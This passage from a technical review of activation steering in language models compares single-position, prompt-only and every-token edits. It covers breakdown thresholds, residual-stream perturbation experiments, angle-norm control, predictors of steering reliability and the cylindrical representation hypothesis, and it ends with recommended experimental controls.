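For five positions with equal weights and λ = 0.1, this gives β = 0.5. Zhu and Zhu compared a single edit with edits of strength 0.1 at 128 positions. Of the strengths they tried for the single edit, the predicted β produced the closest attention outputs. A close match may also reproduce the loss of accuracy, so it is not necessarily desirable.

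Each of the two routes could explain part of these results. In one example, a user asks for instructions to synthesise a dangerous drug. After a single edit at the final prompt token, the model's reply begins with "Sorry" and continues with a refusal. The text route may be enough to explain this, because a reply that starts with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse.

The results on the format tasks are harder to explain by the opening word. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and its answer counted only if the last line had the required form. The edited keys and values at the final prompt token remain available throughout, so the model may read the format from them at the end. The edit could also change the layout of the early reasoning, which could then lead the model to write the required last line. Zhu and Zhu state that their experiments do not distinguish between these mechanisms.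 A further experiment could give the unedited model the steered run's reasoning without its last line and check whether it still uses the format.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Prefix Steering reuses vectors that researchers also apply at every token. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a vector specifically for a few prompt positions. Their standard version adds the vector to the first two and last two prompt tokens at a middle layer, but not to the generated tokens.

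Bao and colleagues learn the edit's strength, a multiplier α, together with its direction v. Earlier methods learned only v and then chose α by sampling hundreds of replies for each vector. Bao and colleagues' analysis of very wide networks indicates that the learning rate for α should grow as the square root of the state's width, while the rate for v should shrink by the same factor. Otherwise, one of the two dominates the training or the updates become unstable.

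The task was to work a given concept into answers to unrelated questions. In one training example, the answer to a question about the colours of Christmas refers to plant pigments and biochemical pathways. The benchmark AxBench uses a language model to grade each reply for relevance, fluency and use of the concept, and combines the grades into a score from 0 to 2. With the better of two training objectives, the prompt-only vectors scored 0.80 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.91 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.10 on Qwen2.5 32B. Vectors trained in the same way for every position scored 0.77, 0.89 and 0.98 on the same models.

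The difference in general ability was much larger. Bao and colleagues also steered the models while they solved school mathematics problems, in prompts of about 1,000 tokens. These are the results with the simpler training objective:

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: correct answers | Gemma 2 9B: steering score | Qwen2.5 32B: correct answers | Qwen2.5 32B: steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.0% | – | 97.0% | – |
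| Written instruction | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector at every position | 8.6% | 0.64 | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 68.4% | 0.49 | 78.2% | 1.04 |

Steering every position left the models almost unable to solve the problems. Steering four prompt tokens did much less damage, but in these long prompts it also had a weaker effect on Gemma. Written instructions had the strongest effect and reduced accuracy the least. Because even they reduced accuracy, some of the loss comes from the odd task of adding an unrelated concept to a calculation.

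Bao and colleagues attribute the effect of their vectors mainly to the KV cache. This must be true for the first two prompt tokens, because edits there can reach later positions only through attention. The edit at the last prompt token also directly changes the prediction of the first word, so it can affect the rest of the reply through the generated text as well. Position mattered in a smaller test on Qwen2.5 32B, which scored only the presence of the concept, again from 0 to 2. With the best settings for each, editing the first four tokens scored 0.97, editing the last four scored 1.24, and editing two at each end scored 1.33. The researchers attribute the weak effect of the first tokens to their content, which is mostly chat formatting that later tokens seldom attend to.

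They also argue that vectors made for every position do not simply carry over to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ and someone would still have to choose a strength. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got good results by editing one position with ordinary difference vectors, though they tuned the strength and their tasks were probably easier to steer with a brief edit. Refusal and politeness are broad behaviors that instruction-tuned models already show, and a reply that starts politely tends to stay polite. The AxBench concepts include end-of-comment markers in code, which a model is unlikely to keep mentioning once it has begun to answer an unrelated question.

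## How strong an edit must be and how it fails

An edit that is too weak leaves the output unchanged, and one that is too strong turns it into nonsense. The usable range of strengths depends on the prompt and on the edit's position, layer and direction. Some researchers measure the damage by comparing next-token probabilities with and without the edit. Others let the model write a whole reply and judge the text. The two measures can disagree, because a reply can become coherent after an odd first word, and an edit that doesn't change the first word can still change later ones through the stored keys and values.

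### The strength at which text breaks down

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B towards 100 concepts, such as C++ syntax. For each concept, they averaged the difference between last-token states with and without the concept, then added a multiple of the resulting vector at one layer. Each model wrote up to 32 tokens, and a larger language model labelled each reply as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. On a sample of 102 replies, these labels matched a human annotator's 94% of the time.

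The researchers looked for the smallest multiple at which most replies began to break down:

| Edited positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every token of the prompt and reply | 3 | 3 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every generated token | 50 | 80 |

These values are rough, and the researchers used them to set the range of strengths for their other tests. Even so, an edit to the last prompt token alone can be about 17 to 27 times as strong as an edit applied everywhere before it ruins the text. Normalisation probably explains part of the gap, because it limits the effect of very large edits. Judging the whole reply also contributes, since one strange token out of 32 need not make a reply corrupted, whereas a next-token test would count it as a failure.

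The number of edited positions does not explain the pattern, because editing every generated token affects up to 32 positions and has the same threshold as editing a single position. The two settings with low thresholds both disturb the entire prompt, so strong edits may not degrade the text as long as later tokens can attend to an intact prompt. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

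The usable range of an edit is best judged by the ratio of the strength that ruins the text to the strength at which the concept first appears. A high threshold for ruining the text is not enough to show that the range is wide, because an edit at one position also has to be stronger than an edit at more positions to have the same effect, as Zhu and Zhu's formula for matching strengths implies. Their Prefix Steering often gave up some control in exchange for accuracy.

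### Disturbing different parts of the state

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, scrambled parts of the state to find out which ones the output depends on. The experiments used ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda divided each state into four parts at right angles to each other:

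- The prediction direction is the unembedding row of the token that the model currently predicts.
- The leading directions are those along which the states for different prompts vary most, once the prediction direction is removed. For questions with one-word answers, there were about four.
- The secondary directions are the next ten or so.
- The remainder is everything else, which is more than 99% of the dimensions.

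One experiment measured only the next token. Guda edited the state once, about an eighth of the way through the layers, and computed the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the edit. Scrambling a part changed its direction but kept its length, while halving it did the reverse. These are averages over the ten models:

| Part of the state | Scrambled | Halved |
|---|---|---|
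| Prediction direction | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Leading directions | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Secondary directions | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| Remainder | 2.846 | 0.047 |

The zero for the prediction direction is a check on the procedure, because a rotation needs at least two dimensions. The remainder has the largest effect mainly because it has so many dimensions. Halving thousands of them had about the same effect as scrambling the four leading ones.

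Guda takes the 60-fold gap in the last row as evidence that direction matters more than length. But scrambling also moves the remainder farther, by about 1.4 times its length compared with 0.5 times for halving. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the extra distance could account for a factor of about eight. Halving the remainder also shortens almost the whole state, which the next normalisation largely undoes. The result still favours direction, but by less than 60-fold.

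### Repair by later layers

Guda also followed the scrambled leading component through the network. The edit turned the component's direction by about 102 degrees on average. By the second-to-last layer, it was within 2 degrees of its normal direction in the seven models with ordinary MLPs. In the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, it was still 1.8 to 4.7 degrees off. On a more varied set of prompts, the component was still 30 degrees off in GPT-OSS 120B.

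Later layers keep adding new content along the same directions, which may outweigh the scrambled part, so the model need not detect and correct an error to recover. Guda leaves out the last layer, where the angle in Mistral 7B jumps from 0.6 to 39.5 degrees, and attributes the jump to the output step. The small change in the next-token distribution is therefore better evidence of repair than the angles.

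If later layers repair an edit, an edit closer to the output should do more immediate damage. Guda tested this on 84 prompts, including stories, code and mathematics in several languages, by editing the remainder once and letting the model write 64 tokens:

| Edit to the remainder | Depth | First token changed | Entire reply unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | about 12% | 64.8% | 6.1% |
| Scrambled | about 70% | 83.3% | 9.6% |
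| Halved | about 12% | 12.4% | 38.8% |
| Halved | about 70% | 28.5% | 47.4% |

The later edit, at 70% of the depth, changed the first token more often, as expected, but it also left more replies unchanged. It may have done so because it alters the cached keys and values in fewer layers. Whether late edits are more harmful therefore depends on whether we look at the first token or the whole reply.

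### Damage to whole replies

To prevent repair, Guda then rotated chosen directions at every generation step, at about 70% of the depth. The prompts were 80 story openings, such as "The submarine had been underwater for three weeks." Guda compared each reply with the unedited one and sorted it into four categories, three of which appear here:

| Rotated directions | Unchanged tokens before the first difference | Essentially the same reply | Different kind of reply | Broken text |
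|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 leading | 1.2 | 1.7% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| 16 secondary | 5.6 | 10.1% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Next 33 to 51 | 6.5 | 12.2% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 12 random | – | 67.2% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The remaining replies were of the same kind as the original but had different content. In an example from the more varied prompts, Llama 8B continues an argument about consciousness without an edit. With the leading directions rotated, it comments that the user's question is incomplete. With the secondary directions rotated, it reproduces the original continuation for 25 tokens and then discusses the philosopher David Chalmers.

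The one-time edits did not reveal this difference, because scrambling the leading directions changed the next-token distribution about as much as scrambling the secondary ones. The experiments differ in depth, prompts and duration, but they show why a next-token score is a poor substitute for reading the replies.

The random control is weaker than it looks because it matches the number of leading directions but not the size of the edit. On average, 12 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain only 0.3% of a vector's squared length. The leading directions hold as much of the variation between prompts as 12 directions can, so rotating them probably moves the state much further. That extra distance may explain part of their larger effect. The paper is also inconsistent about which token positions the edits covered, so we cannot attribute the damage to the final input position alone.

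Editing a small part of the remainder can also break the output. Guda found the directions along which the remainder changes most from one generated token to the next, and usually kept 64 of them. Rotating these produced broken text in 92.3% of replies. In another test, replacing the whole remainder with its value from the previous step changed every reply by the second token.

### Rotating a state or lengthening it

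Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the length of a state. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, controlled the two separately. Let r be the length of the original state, s the concept's direction, and v the direction of the part of the state at right angles to s, with s and v both of length 1. The edited state is

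y = β r (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

γ is the cosine similarity between the edited state and the concept vector s, and β is the factor by which the edit changes the state's length. When β = 1, the edit only rotates the state. Simply adding s increases both γ and β. For example, if the original state is at right angles to s, adding enough of s to reach γ = 0.7 makes the state 1.4 times as long.

Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes worked almost equally well on full states and on states rescaled to length 1, but were close to chance when given only the length. This agrees with Haim and McNamee's finding that direction tracks the prediction better than length does.

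They then edited every token at 75% of each model's depth. At γ = 0.7, pure rotation raised perplexity far more than an addition that reached the same angle, and it also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Lengthening the rotated state by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measures of the intended effect by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They didn't try a larger increase, so the best length may be greater.

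The researchers scored sampled 128-token replies for sentiment and toxicity, and used multiple-choice questions for truthfulness. They computed perplexity on existing Wikipedia passages, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not write, so the evidence that extra length protects fluency is indirect.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more room for information other than the concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because for a fixed γ the concept takes up the same share of the state at any length, and the next layer receives practically the same normalised copy. Extra length does make the later layers' additions smaller relative to the stream, so it might help by limiting how much those layers change the state in response to an unusual input.

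The benefit of restoring the representation's original length also depends on the editing method. Restoring it made little difference when the researchers added the same vector to every token's representation, instead of adjusting the strength for each token to reach a fixed angle. Their results support controlling the angle and length separately, but do not give a general rule for the length.

### Predicting when a vector will fail

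A steering vector that works on average can still shift the output the wrong way on some prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of questions about a model's attitudes. One question tests for a preference for immediate rewards by offering a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week.

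For each set, Braun took 250 questions and, for each one, subtracted the state after the other answer from the state after the answer that shows the behaviour. Braun averaged these differences to get a steering vector and added it at layer 13. On 500 new questions, Braun measured how much the vector raised the next-token logit of the desired answer relative to that of the other answer. The vector lowered this relative logit for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets.

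Two measures, both available before any steering, predicted which vectors would be unreliable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. The other is how well the two groups of states separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √((variance₁ + variance₂) / 2)

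If the group means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Sets with higher agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

Changing the prompt format to make the individual differences agree more closely does not necessarily improve steering. Braun also tried training prompts with explicit instructions or worked examples, which increased agreement, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable overall. Agreement can still help to compare behaviours under one prompt format.

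A trained classifier's high accuracy is a poor predictor of whether steering will work. Even for behaviours that were hard to steer, Braun found directions that separated the two groups of training states almost completely. With 1,000 training states of 4,096 numbers each, a classifier can nearly always find such a direction, whatever the labels.

### The cylindrical hypothesis

Braun's measures rank whole sets of questions. Gao and colleagues propose the cylindrical representation hypothesis to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. They assume that concepts correspond to directions in the state and that these directions overlap, as they must if there are more concepts than dimensions.

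For a given prompt, the central axis of the cylinder runs from the original state to a state that leads to a fluent reply with the concept. The difference between these states is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel. A steering vector averaged over other prompts usually has some perpendicular component. According to the hypothesis, this component helps the target concept appear if that concept dominates it, and delays or suppresses the concept if other concepts dominate. Gao and colleagues summarise the perpendicular directions as a plane and call its helpful and unhelpful regions sectors.

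The steering vector and the axis determine the size of the sideways component but not its effect. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A difference of (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of the third concept, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. The axis is the same either way, but the mixture of concepts differs, so the helpful sector can differ. Gao and colleagues prove that the steering vector and the axis alone cannot reliably identify the sector. The proof does not rule out predicting it from more information, such as the prompt's full state.

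Their experiments support parts of this account. When they shrank the sideways component, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. This fits the idea that the component both promotes the concept and destabilises the text. But shrinking one component also shortens the whole vector, which could by itself delay both effects.

In another test, prompts with similar axes did not need similar edit strengths for the concept to appear in the reply (the correlation was −0.03). The hypothesis predicts this, but noisy labels could also hide a real relation.

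The researchers also measured how well different edits produced a target sentence. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis but by only 0.51 between directions in the plane, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for randomly chosen axes and planes. Direction in the plane therefore had a measurable effect, but on average a much smaller one than movement along the axis. The test also can't distinguish a cylinder from other shapes, because we can describe any set of vectors by one main direction and two others at right angles to it.

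### Checks for an editing result

The first control to look for is a random edit of the same size at the same layer and positions. If the edit is a rotation, the control should move the state the same distance. Rotating the same number of directions does not guarantee this. Several random draws are better than one, because a random direction can overlap with a meaningful one by chance.

The test prompts should be separate from those used to build the vector and choose its strength. The results should also include the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, because the average can move the right way even when a third of them do not and instead reverse. New wordings are a harder test than new questions in the same format. Braun cites work by Tan and colleagues in which steering had smaller effects when the instructions around the question changed.

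An edit should leave other outputs intact. A next-token study should report the top token or the whole distribution, because a third token may overtake the two being compared. A study of replies should include unrelated tasks, such as the school mathematics problems that Bao and colleagues used.

Finally, researchers should compare the edit with a written instruction on the same prompts and measure both the intended effect and the side effects, as the studies by Bao and colleagues and by Zhu and Zhu do. Aparin and Gaintseva compare steering methods only with each other, so their results cannot show whether a sentence in the prompt would have been enough.
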